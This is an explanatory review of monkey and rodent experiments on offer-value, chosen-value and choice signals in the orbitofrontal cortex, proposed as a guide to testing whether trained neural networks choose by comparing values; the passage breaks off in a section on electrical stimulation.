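# Offer-value and chosen-value signals in the brain as a guide to finding value comparison in trained networks

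## What does it mean to choose by comparing values?

An economic choice, such as picking a dish from a menu or one job over another, is one where the right answer depends on the chooser's own preferences. Since the eighteenth century, economists have explained such choices by proposing that people assign each option a value, a single quantity for how good it is to them, then compare the values and take the option with the highest. Around the turn of this century, neuroscientists began to look for these values in the activity of single brain cells, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes.

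A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, computer programs that acquire their abilities through training instead of hand-written rules. Even if a network learns to choose well and its builders can record every number inside it, nobody may know whether it chose by comparing the alternatives. Neuroscientists have spent more than two decades working on tests for such comparison in animals, and some of those tests may also work on networks.

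### The two-juice task

Much of the evidence from monkeys comes from one task. On each trial, a monkey chooses between some drops of juice A and some drops of juice B, then drinks the juice it chose. The amounts change from trial to trial, so the monkey sometimes has to give up its favourite juice to get more of the other. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad used this task in experiments they published in 2006. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that generally prefers grape juice to apple. If it takes the grape only half the time when offered one unit of grape or three of apple, then one unit of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey.

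This ratio is the relative value of the two juices. To find it, experimenters plot how often the monkey takes B against the ratio of the quantities on offer. The result is a choice curve, usually S-shaped, and a common formula for it is

P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + (ρ · q_A / q_B)^η)

where q_A and q_B are the numbers of drops, ρ is the relative value and η sets the steepness. The curve crosses one half where q_B equals ρ times q_A, which is the point of indifference. A steep curve means consistent choices. With ρ = 3, a monkey offered 1 drop of A against 4 of B takes B about 76% of the time if η is 4 and about 95% of the time if η is 10. The monkey never reports a value. Experimenters infer it, and they usually assume along the way that two drops are worth twice as much as one.

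### One trial, six quantities

Once we know the relative value of the two juices, we can calculate the other values from it. Suppose a monkey values one drop of juice A as much as three drops of juice B, and always chooses the better offer with a movement to the left or right. The table gives values in drops of B. Juice A is on the left in the two menus with one drop of it and on the right in the menu with two.

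| Menu | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Choice identity | Chosen value | Action value (left / right) | State value | Policy (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A against 2B | 3 | 2 | A | 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 | 100% / 0% |
| 1A against 4B | 3 | 4 | B | 4 | 3 / 4 | 4 | 0% / 100% |
| 2A against 4B | 6 | 4 | A | 6 | 4 / 6 | 6 | 0% / 100% |

Offer value is the subjective value of one available option, whether or not the monkey takes it. One drop of A has an offer value of 3 whether the alternative is two drops of B, when the monkey chooses A, or four, when it chooses B. Chosen value is the value of the option the monkey takes, regardless of its kind. Choice identity is which option the monkey takes, regardless of its value. The monkey chooses A when offered 1A against 2B and when offered 2A against 4B, so the choice identity is the same, but the chosen value doubles from 3 to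 6. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis has found neurons for each of these three quantities, and treats offer value as the input to the decision and the other two as its output.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and programs learn from reward. Action value is the expected reward of one particular action, such as a movement to the left. If the experimenter swaps the sides of the two juices, the action values swap too, but the offer values do not change. A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action. State value is the expected reward from the situation as a whole, and it equals the average of the action values weighted by the policy.

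If a monkey never errs, state value and chosen value are the same, so their columns match. They differ when choices are noisy. If a monkey choosing between 1A and 2B takes the better offer 90% of the time, the state value is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on every such trial, while the chosen value is 3 on most trials and 2 on the rest. This difference is small and easy to miss in a recording, but it matters because an agent can estimate state value well without having valued any option separately.

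A comparison mechanism is a process that takes in the values of two or more options and produces an output that depends on which value is largest. In the two-juice task, it would take in the offer values and produce the choice.

### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

Nothing so far requires such a mechanism to exist. Economists have mostly claimed only that people behave as if they compared values. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cites Milton Friedman's comparison to a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry, though he may not.

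The simplest alternative to comparing values is to memorise a list of choices. Someone who has memorised "1A against 2B, take A; 1A against 4B, take B; 2A against 4B, take A" can make every choice in the table without valuing anything. Hayden and Niv describe how a system could learn something similar from reward. An actor-critic algorithm has a critic, which learns state values, and an actor, which holds the policy. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Neither component stores action values. Suppose the actions W, X, Y and Z yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and so always take Y. No other policy would earn more juice, but the weights don't show that Z yields as much as Y, or that X yields more than W.

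A chooser can also stop at the first option that is good enough. Herbert Simon introduced this idea in 1955 and called it satisficing. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes it as a search for an alternative that meets an aspiration level. In an experiment by Caplin and colleagues, reviewed in *A simple satisficing model*, participants under time pressure tended to take the first option that met their aspiration level. For the juices, the rule might be to accept A if there are at least two drops of it, otherwise accept B if there are at least four drops of it, and otherwise take A. This rule gives A, B and A for the three menus in the table, the same choices as comparing values, but the chooser never compares the two offers.

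An experimenter who suspected this rule could test for it by offering 2A against 7B, where B is worth more (7 against 6) but the rule still yields A. Good choices from menus an agent has never seen are also evidence against a bare list. But a few extra thresholds would correct the rule for 2A against 7B, and some shortcuts already give the right choices without any changes.

Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, proved this for a broad class of choices between two options. Their simplest case is a pair of gambles, each with a probability of paying out and an amount. Write the probabilities as P + p and P − p and the amounts as R + r and R − r, so that P and R are the averages. The gamble with P + p and R + r has the higher expected value when

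(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r), which simplifies to p/P > −r/R.

Each side of the simplified inequality involves only one attribute. When one gamble has the better odds and the other the larger prize, a chooser can therefore find the attribute on which they differ more, relative to its average, and take the gamble that is better on that attribute. For example, if one gamble offers a 60% chance of 5 drops and the other a 40% chance of 8, the probabilities differ by 40% of their average and the amounts by 46% of theirs, so the rule picks the gamble for 8 drops. That gamble also has the higher expected value, 3.2 drops against 3.0. The two procedures always make the same choice, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them.

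Padoa-Schioppa (2015) replied in a commentary also titled *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*. The rule needs a scale for each attribute, and flavour has none. It makes no sense to call apple flavour larger or smaller than orange flavour except in terms of how much the chooser likes them, which is subjective value again. This argument rules out Piantadosi and Hayden's form of the rule for juices, but it does not rule out every shortcut. A monkey could store the exchange rate of three and take B whenever q_B / q_A is greater than 3. This gives the same choices as the rearranged rule q_B > 3q_A, which compares offer values, but the intermediate steps differ because the ratio rule never computes a value for either offer on its own.

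There is still reason to expect values, at least when there are many goods. Ten juices make 45 pairs, each with its own exchange rate, but ten values are enough to compare every pair. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) relies on a general argument of this kind, that without value there are far too many trade-offs between goods to encode. This is a good argument about what an efficient system would do, but whether a given brain or network does it remains an empirical question.

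Response times can sometimes separate accounts that choices alone cannot. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, trained starlings on six options that differed in the number of food pellets and the delay before they arrived. They proposed that each option triggers its own build-up towards a peck, at a speed that depends on how profitable the option is, and that the bird takes the option whose build-up finishes first. If the birds instead weighed the options against each other on the spot, choosing should take extra time. In nine birds, responses were on average as fast or faster when two options were present than when one was, and the gain was largest for the least-preferred options, as this race model predicts. Whether such a race counts as comparison depends partly on how comparison is defined, because the outcome depends on which value is larger even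 though neither build-up takes in both values.

### What hangs on it for a trained agent

Weighing alternatives and reacting to a familiar menu can lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose juice A turns bitter, so that a drop of it is worth one drop of B instead of three. An agent that compares values has to revise only one number, and it then takes B from all three menus in the table. An agent with a list keeps taking A from two of them until new experience corrects the entries.

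Knowing how an agent was trained is not enough to tell whether it chooses by comparing values. Sripada distinguishes value that operates while an agent learns from value that operates when it decides. Policy gradient methods train an agent by adjusting its action probabilities directly, and total reward determines the size of each adjustment. The trained agent can then act on the probabilities alone. Sripada counts these methods as support for the view that value underlies choice, while Hayden and Niv count them as a way to choose without value. They agree that a trained network may have learned from reward and still compare no values when it acts.

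Some worries about advanced AI depend on this sort of internal fact. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper treats this as a property of the system's structure, not its input-output behaviour. A network that compares two juices falls well short of this definition, but ranking candidates by a score is one part of what the definition requires.

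An agent's past behaviour also gives only limited information about what it will decide in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this even on the assumption that the agent maximises utility according to an internal model of the world. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI chooses treatments, and two different internal models fit everything the observer has seen. If the patients are given a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the two models imply opposite treatments.

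*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that reading goals from internal states also rests on contestable assumptions, since someone has to decide what an internal state means and how finely to specify the goal. Value comparison is a narrower thing to look for than a goal, and a large part of the two-juice task's appeal is that it mostly fixes what those states mean in advance.

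### Looking inside a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit combines the signals it receives into one number, its activation, which roughly corresponds to a neuron's firing rate. Units usually sit in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. In a recurrent network, activations also feed back in at the next time step, so the network can hold one offer in memory until another arrives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods researchers use to study these units and their activations, and three of those methods come up often.

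A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the offer value of A, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, or even that the network computes that quantity rather than a correlated one. When Piantadosi and Hayden simulated their one-attribute rule, the difference on the deciding attribute correlated at 0.83 with the difference in expected value. A probe for value could therefore do fairly well on a network that chooses without computing values.

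Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network to see which abilities it loses. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained recurrent networks on tasks modelled on those the monkeys performed, then ablated the recurrent connections. The networks could no longer choose, but they still carried information about value.

Steering means adding a fixed pattern of changes across many units, called a direction, to a network's activations to see how its behaviour changes. If adding the direction for the offer value of B makes the network choose B where it used to choose A, the direction probably affects the choice. But the same result would follow if the direction pushed the network towards the B response whatever the offers were.

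## What do orbitofrontal neurons encode during a choice?

In the 2006 experiments, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from single neurons in the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys did the two-juice task. The monkey began each trial by looking at the centre of a screen. Two groups of coloured squares then appeared, one on each side. Their colour showed which juice was on offer, and their number showed how much. A signal to respond came one to two seconds later. The monkey then moved its eyes to the offer it wanted, and the juice arrived about three-quarters of a second after that. The juices switched sides pseudo-randomly, and some trials had only one offer.

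Padoa Schioppa (2010), in *Choices, Values and Neurons*, describes a session in which juice A was water and juice B was low-sugar Kool-Aid. The monkey was indifferent between one drop of water and 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid. This exchange rate differs between monkeys, juice pairs and even sessions, so the experimenters measured it in every session.

Offering two juices separates value from amount and taste. If a monkey drank only one juice, a cell that counted drops would look the same as a cell that tracked value. With two juices at an exchange rate of three, a cell that tracks the value of the chosen juice should fire equally when the monkey takes one drop of A and when it takes three drops of B. A cell that counts drops should fire more for the three drops of B, and a cell that registers only taste should fire the same for any number of drops of one juice.

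This makes it possible to estimate the relative value of two juices from a neuron's firing. The experimenter plots the cell's firing against the number of drops, then fits one line to the trials where the monkey chose A and another to the trials where it chose B. If the cell tracks value, the ratio of the first slope to the second should equal the relative value of the juices. For one cell that Padoa-Schioppa presents, the ratio was 3.0, give or take 1.4, and the monkey's choices in that session gave a relative value of 3.2. The margin is wide, but a cell whose firing depended only on the number of drops would have given a ratio of 1.

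Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, used satiety as another way to separate value from taste. Each option was a bundle of two liquid rewards, and as the monkeys drank over the session, one liquid lost its appeal faster than the other. The monkeys' choices shifted accordingly, and orbitofrontal responses shifted with them. A signal for taste or amount would not have changed, because the liquids themselves stayed the same.

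### How the three groups emerged

*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes how Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory narrowed down the many variables a cell could still be tracking. The unit of analysis is a "response", the activity of one cell in one time window, such as the half-second after the offers appear, so one cell can contribute several responses. The researchers average the firing rate over all trials with the same two offers and the same choice, and keep the response only if the rate differs reliably between these trial types (p < 0.001). Then they fit a straight line to the response against each candidate variable separately. A variable counts as explaining the response if the slope differs significantly from zero.

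Many responses pass this test for more than one candidate variable, so the researchers selected variables across the whole population, using two procedures. A stepwise procedure adds one variable at a time, as long as each new one explains at least 5% of responses. A best-subset procedure compares whole sets of variables and keeps the set that best explains the population. In 2006 both procedures selected the offer value of A, the offer value of B, the chosen value and the choice identity. Other candidates did significantly worse, including the value of the rejected juice, the difference between the two values and their total. The researchers then assigned each response to the selected variable that fitted it most closely.

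The firing rate of an offer value cell rises almost linearly with the number of drops of its juice, while that of a choice identity cell is nearly binary, high when the monkey chooses one juice and low when it chooses the other. Some cells in the value groups fire less as value rises. Pooling two experiments, Padoa-Schioppa counted 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses, so the two groups are similar in size. The laboratory found the same four variables in later recordings from 1,008 neurons in two monkeys.

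Most neurons in the region belong to none of these groups. In a later experiment, the activity of 35% of 786 cells varied with the offers and the choice (Cai and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019, *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*).

This method's weakness is that the candidate variables are correlated. When a monkey chooses consistently, the chosen value is the larger of the two offer values, so over many menus it rises and falls with one of them. The table shows this for an exchange rate of three, with values in drops of B.

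| Menu | Offer value of B | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|
| 1A against 1B | 1 | 3 |
| 1A against 2B | 2 | 3 |
| 1A against 4B | 4 | 4 |
| 1A against 6B | 6 | 6 |
| 1A against 10B | 10 | 10 |
| 2A against 1B | 1 | 6 |
| 3A against 1B | 1 | 9 |

Over the first five menus the two columns correlate at 0.98, so they would be very hard to tell apart with noisy neurons. Adding the last two menus lowers the correlation to 0.52. The monkeys' sessions included offers of two and three drops of A against one of B, and these trials provide much of the evidence for distinguishing an offer value cell from a chosen value cell.

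Chosen value and the value of the better offer differ only when the monkey takes the worse offer, so experimenters can't separate them just by changing which offers they present. Such trials mostly occur when the monkey is nearly indifferent between the offers, and the two values are then close. The regressions also compare only the variables that researchers chose to include, and some researchers doubt that the selected variables are values at all.

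### The same value whatever the alternative

A comparison needs inputs that do not already depend on its result. If a cell for apple juice fired at different rates depending on whether the alternative was grape juice or water, its signal for apple would already depend on the alternative before the two were compared. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested for this in a second study, published in 2008, offering three juices in all three possible pairs. They recorded 557 neurons over 124 sessions.

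The monkeys' own choices provided a first check. If one drop of A is worth two of B, and one drop of B is worth three of C, then one drop of A should be worth six of C. In general the exchange rates should satisfy

n_AB × n_BC = n_AC

where n_AB is the number of drops of B that match one drop of A, and so on. This is a quantitative form of transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon (the Harvard Gazette's example) should also prefer lobster to salmon.

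Neurons that encoded the value of one juice did so independently of which juice was the alternative, a property called menu invariance. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) connect this property to transitive choice. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A by comparing values, those values must change with the menu, because no fixed values could produce all three choices. Choices based on menu-invariant values are therefore always transitive, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai propose that this may be why animals and people usually choose transitively. Transitive choices alone don't show that values are menu-invariant, since a memorised list of choices can also be transitive, so the recordings provide evidence that behaviour could not. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also note that carefully designed menus can lead people to violate transitivity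 systematically, and that nobody had yet looked for the conditions under which menu invariance fails.

Some value signals in the region are not menu invariant. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two images, one after the other, that each signified a value. When the second image appeared, many neurons encoded the difference between the two values, which changes whenever the alternative does. The 2006 analysis had rejected value difference. Timing may explain the discrepancy. When both offers appear together, a difference signal may exist only briefly or in few cells, while a monkey that already holds one value in mind can compare the second with it as soon as it appears. A difference signal would be closer to a comparison than an offer-value signal is, because it depends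 on both options.

### A common scale, and a complication

To be compared, offers also have to be valued on a common scale. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which the options differed in the delay before the juice, the probability of getting it or the physical effort it took. Orbitofrontal cells combined these factors with the quantity of juice in the direction that the animals' choices implied. In one study they review, by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons' activity reflected that trade-off. In rats, however, different groups of cells encoded the amount of food and the delay, which is not what we would expect if the cells encoded value on a single scale.

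Even in monkeys, equal firing does not mean equal value. The firing rate of an offer value cell is roughly

r = c₀ + Δr · V / ΔV

where c₀ is the baseline rate, V is the value on offer, ΔV is the range of values that the monkey has been meeting lately and Δr is the range of firing rates the cell can use. If a cell has 20 spikes per second to work with and values run from 0 to 5, each unit of value adds 4 spikes per second. If values run from 0 to 10, each unit adds only 2. This is range adaptation. It seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials to complete, although part of it happens from one trial to the next. The range of firing also does not depend on whether a cell's juice is the preferred one, so the best offer of a mediocre juice can drive its cells as hard as the best offer of a favourite drives its own.

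Range adaptation is compatible with menu invariance, because menu invariance concerns the alternative on the current trial, while the range builds up over many trials. But range adaptation creates a puzzle for any account in which the brain chooses by comparing the firing of the two groups of cells. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Suppose juice A comes in quantities from 0 to 2 drops and juice B from 0 to 5. One drop of A is half of its maximum, so it produces the same firing as 2.5 drops of B, and the monkey should be indifferent between them. If the maximum for B rises to 10 drops, then after the B cells adapt, one drop of A produces the same firing as 5 drops of B. The monkey's exchange rate should have doubled, though its taste for the juices hasn't changed. On such an account, an experimenter could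 create any exchange rate by adjusting the ranges.

Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions, each with two blocks of trials. Between blocks, they halved or doubled the range of one juice. If the brain compared raw firing rates, the exchange rates in the two blocks should have differed by a factor of about 2. The actual ratio averaged 1.006, so something after the offer value cells must undo the adaptation.

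They propose that the connections carrying each juice's signal onwards change strength in proportion to its range of values. In the example, suppose one drop of A is worth 2.5 drops of B. The values of A then run up to 5, and those of B run up to 10 after the change. One drop of A and five drops of B both produce half of the maximum firing. Multiplying by 5 for A and by 10 for B recovers their values of 2.5 and 5, so the monkey correctly prefers the five drops of B. The behavioural result shows that some correction of this sort takes place, but not that it happens in the connections.

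Range adaptation is useful even though its effect has to be cancelled later, because neurons are noisy and their firing rates are limited. If most of a cell's firing range were set aside for large values that never occurred, the small values actually on offer would produce similar firing rates, and the monkey would take the worse offer more often. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, when firing rises linearly with value, complete range adaptation followed by a correction gives the highest expected payoff.

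The linear coding is not optimal. In one session, juice A came in quantities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 drops on 39, 169, 19 and 20 trials respectively. To transmit as much information as possible about the offers, a cell's firing rate should follow the cumulative share of trials, which rises from 16% at zero drops to 84% at one, 92% at two and 100% at three. The cell would then use most of its firing range for the step from zero to one drop. The recorded cells instead changed their firing by roughly equal amounts with each added drop, and the same held on average across 447 offer value responses. The responses rescale to fit the context but do not change shape. The researchers calculate that the animal loses little as a result, and they suggest that linear coding may make transitive choices easier.

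### Goods, places and movements

Several brain areas carry value signals, often tied to a location or a movement. Neurons in the parietal cortex, for instance, respond to the value of a particular location or action, according to the chapter *Neuronal representations of value*. In the 2006 recordings, by contrast, a cell for the offer value of apple juice responded the same way whether that offer appeared on the left or right of the screen, so it encoded an offer value in the strict sense rather than an action value. The responses of chosen value cells also did not depend on the direction of the eye movement.

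When a movement takes effort, a chooser might need to combine value and effort in the part of the brain that plans movements, and make the decision there. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa designed a task to test this. The colour of the symbols again indicated the juice and their number the quantity, but their shape now indicated whether getting the juice would take a short or a long eye movement. The offers stayed on the screen for one second. One second after they vanished, two targets appeared at locations the monkey could not have predicted. Until then, the monkey knew how much effort each juice would take but not where it would have to look.

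The monkeys were somewhat less willing to choose the juice that required the longer movement. Neurons encoded the outcome of the choice well before the targets appeared, when there was no particular movement to plan, so the monkeys could decide between goods first and work out the movement later. Location had little influence on the cells. The activity of 4.5% varied with where juice A had appeared and that of 8% with the location of the chosen target, compared with 35% that varied with the offers and the choice. The researchers excluded sessions in which a monkey clearly favoured targets on one side. That was reasonable for their question, but it limits the result to animals that did not already favour a particular movement.

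Some cells in this task tracked the value of the low-effort or high-effort option instead of the value of juice A or juice B. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa conclude that the region can label options differently to suit the task. With the same animals and design, *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* reports that neurons in a neighbouring part of the frontal lobe encoded the eye movement and the chosen value but did not appear to encode offer values under any labelling.

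### From offers to outcome

If offer values are the inputs to a comparison and the choice is its output, signals for offer values should appear before signals for the choice. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic* (Livi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed images of activity in 9,347 neurons of 14 mice that chose between two juices. Each offer was presented as an odour, whose identity indicated the type of juice and whose concentration indicated the quantity. Signals for the value of each juice appeared first, together with signals for which side the preferred juice was on. Signals for the value of the offer on each side followed 300 to 460 milliseconds later, depending on how the researchers measured the delay. Signals for the side the mouse would choose appeared last.

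The order fits a process that begins with the value of each good, links it to a location and ends with a choice. It would also fit a region that receives the offer values and later receives the result of a decision made elsewhere. Timing alone can't distinguish these possibilities, which is why stimulation experiments such as those in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* are so important.

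Averages over many trials also hide what happens within a single decision. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis studied this in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (2016). They recorded from many orbitofrontal neurons at once while monkeys chose between pictures that they had learned to associate with rewards. They trained a classifier on trials with only one picture to identify the picture's value from the pattern of activity, then applied it, moment by moment, to trials with two pictures. The population alternated between the pattern it showed for one option alone and the pattern it showed for the other, rather than settling into a steady blend of both values. The way it alternated predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver.

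Noise alone would produce some switching, because a classifier that has to pick one value at each moment will sometimes pick the wrong one. The link to decision speed is harder to dismiss, since classifier noise shouldn't predict how long a monkey takes to choose. If the alternation is real, averaging may partly explain why two groups of cells appear to encode both offers at the same time. A circuit could still compare values that it represents in turn, if something stores one value while the other is active.

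### One variable per cell, or mixtures?

Most models of how the orbitofrontal cortex compares values assume separate pools of neurons, one for each offer value and others for the outcome. In this kind of code, called categorical, each neuron tracks one variable from a short list. The alternative is a mixed code, in which each neuron responds to several variables in proportions that vary smoothly from neuron to neuron. Mixed codes seem to be common in other parts of the frontal lobe.

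The laboratory first argued for categories by comparing how well two variables fit each response. If cells specialise, most should fit one variable clearly better than the other, with few in between, and the recordings showed this gap. Onken and colleagues, who include Padoa-Schioppa, then used artificial data to show that the argument is unsound. A smooth, banana-shaped spread of cells can produce a gap when a third group lies nearby, and two separate groups can fail to produce one if the analyst defines a variable slightly wrongly.

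Their replacement starts without any candidate variables. With nine types of trial, each response is a list of nine average firing rates, or a point in nine-dimensional space. The researchers subtract the mean and scale every point to the same length, so that only the pattern of the response matters, not its strength. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby points without any information about juices or values. Separately, the researchers place the candidate variables in the same space and assign each response to the nearest one. If the two groupings agree more than chance would predict, the cells form categories and the variables describe them.

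Onken and colleagues found clusters in all the time windows they examined. When they asked for four variables, the best match was the familiar set of both offer values, the chosen value and the choice identity. But agreement was highest with only two variables, the value of A when the monkey chose A and the value of B when it chose B. They attribute this to their measure being conservative and to correlations between variables in the task. They may well be right, but the clustering is better evidence that categories exist than that there are exactly these four.

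As a control, they shuffled responses across neurons within each trial type, and the clusters disappeared. This shows only that the responses were not random, because a population of smooth mixtures would also lose its structure when shuffled. They also applied a test that Raposo and colleagues had earlier used to argue that neurons in the rodent parietal cortex do *not* form categories. The test indicated clear categories in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, which is stronger evidence than the shuffle because the same test had given the opposite result elsewhere.

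Another laboratory reached a similar conclusion in rats. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) used a task that combined perceptual judgements with value, giving 42 conditions to compare. They clustered orbitofrontal neurons into nine groups by their response profiles, then matched the profiles to variables in a simple model of choice.

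Blanchard, Piantadosi and Hayden came to the opposite view in 2018. Their monkeys chose between two gambles. One was informative, meaning that the animal would learn the outcome soon after choosing, and the other revealed the outcome only at the end of the trial. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron responded to the stakes and to informativeness. The neurons were spread over all combinations of the two responses, whereas in a categorical code most would be expected to respond to only one of the variables.

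Onken and colleagues reply that the cells may be categorical when described with different variables. For example, if a neuron tracks only the offer value of the informative gamble, its firing depends on the stakes, but only for that gamble. A regression on stakes and informativeness would find effects of both, and the analysis would classify the neuron as mixed. This objection is fair, because testing one pair of variables can't show that a code is mixed, but it establishes only that a categorical code could have produced the data.

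More recent work suggests that some orbitofrontal neurons encode one variable and others encode several. Livi and colleagues re-analysed their mouse data with a regression that lets a neuron respond to several variables but drops any that add little. Of the 2,708 neurons that varied with the task, the regression kept one variable for 48% and two or more for 52%. The second figure may be too high, because the variables were correlated and the correlations among the neurons' coefficients closely followed those in the task. The count also combines time windows, so a neuron that tracked an offer value early in the trial and the chosen side later would count as mixed even if it never tracked both at once. Livi and colleagues warn against reading much into the proportions. They also cite a 2025 conference poster by Crimmins and colleagues, again including Padoa-Schioppa, whose laboratory had long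 argued for categories. The poster reported that most orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys are mixed, and that the population is categorical for some variables but not for others.

### Values as directions in a population

A comparison requires a way to recover the two values separately, which a population of mixed neurons can provide, so separate cells aren't strictly necessary. If each neuron's firing rate is treated as one coordinate, the activity of the whole population at any moment is a single point, which moves in some direction as the value of an offer rises. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) found separate directions for value and for choice in monkeys that weighed costs against benefits, even though responses in the region are complex.

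In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) studied how a population of neurons represents two offers. They analysed 929 neurons from five brain areas, including 242 from the orbitofrontal cortex. Monkeys saw two gambles one after the other, on opposite sides of a screen, and then chose one. If the population represented value and position independently, its activity would indicate that one offer was good and the other poor, and that one was on the left and the other on the right, but not which side the good offer was on.

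Different directions for the left and right offers solve this. Take an invented case with just two neurons. Each unit of value on the left moves the activity by (1, 0), and each unit on the right moves it by (0.6, 0.8). A left offer worth 3 and a right offer worth 2 together give

3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6)

Only the right offer affects the second neuron, so the right offer's value is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. Subtracting that offer's contribution from the first neuron's activity leaves 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 for the left offer. If both offers moved the activity in the same direction, only their total value of 5 could be recovered, so the two values could not be compared.

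The two directions in this example have a correlation of 0.6. With equal, independent noise in both neurons, the error in each recovered value is 1.25 times the noise. The error would be 3.2 times the noise at a correlation of 0.95, and equal to the noise if the directions were at right angles. Right angles give the smallest error, but a circuit that learned to read value from offers on the left would then learn nothing about offers on the right. With some overlap, part of what it learned on one side carries over to the other.

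Johnston and colleagues found such a compromise in the orbitofrontal cortex. The directions for left and right offers overlapped significantly, but significantly less than they would if only noise separated them. Once both offers had appeared, the directions for the first and the second were at right angles. About 12% of the orbitofrontal neurons responded to value in a way that changed with the side of the screen, which seems to contradict the juice experiments, where responses did not depend on location. This may be because a monkey choosing between juices can label the offers by type, while these gambles differed only in their odds and stakes, so position and order were the obvious ways to tell them apart.

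The calculation shows that a simple readout could recover both values from the population, whether or not the brain contains one. Johnston and colleagues therefore looked at the monkeys' mistakes. On error trials, the activity tended to resemble what it would have been if the values on the left and right had been swapped. It did not resemble a swap of the first and second offers, and the monkeys' final choice was between left and right. The geometry also predicted more mistakes when both gambles were very good or both were very poor than when both were middling, even with the same difference in value, and the monkeys' choices matched this prediction.

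## How do experiments show that value signals drive the choice?

The evidence described so far comes from recordings, which can't show whether the orbitofrontal cortex helps make the decision or only receives its result. To find out whether value signals drive the choice, experimenters change the activity and see how the choices change. They have done this with electric currents in monkeys and with light in rats and mice, two methods that correspond roughly to steering and ablation in artificial networks.

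### Shifting the choice curve and flattening it

The stimulation studies write the choice curve as

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, log is the natural logarithm, and a₀ and a₁ are numbers chosen to fit the animal's choices. The curve crosses one half where the expression in brackets is zero, so the relative value is exp(−a₀/a₁). The steepness is a₁. The curve has almost the same shape as the one given by the earlier formula, though a steepness of 4 now means a somewhat steeper curve.

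Suppose a monkey has a relative value of 3 and a steepness of 4. The table shows how often it chooses juice B at these values, after juice A gains value and the relative value rises to 4, or after the steepness instead falls to 2.

| Drops of B per drop of A | Original | Relative value 4 | Steepness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
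| 6 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

When A gains value, the monkey takes B less often at every ratio. When the steepness halves, every choice probability moves towards one half, so the monkey takes B more often where A is the better offer and less often where B is. At a ratio of 4, both changes make the monkey take B less often, so an experiment that tested only that ratio could not distinguish them.

Altering one juice's value should therefore shift the curve, and damaging the comparison should flatten it. The reverse inference is safer for a shift than for a flattening, because noisy values also flatten the curve. Suppose that on each trial independent, normally distributed errors affect the logarithm of A's value, the logarithm of B's value and the comparison of the two. The steepness is then 1/σ, where

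σ² = σ_A² + σ_B² + σ_C²

and the three terms are the variances of those errors. A steepness of 4 means a total variance of 0.0625, and a steepness of 2 means 0.25. The additional 0.19 could have entered at any of the three points and the curve would look the same. Anyone who wants to attribute a flatter curve to the comparison needs a further argument.

### Adding value with an electric current

Vision researchers had already used currents in this way. Neurons in the middle temporal area of a monkey's brain respond to motion in a preferred direction, and neurons with the same preference sit together. A weak current there biased monkeys' reports towards the direction nearby neurons preferred, while a strong one made the reports more variable. In the orbitofrontal cortex, however, cells for juice A and juice B are mixed together, so a current excites both kinds and an experimenter cannot simply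 add value to one juice.

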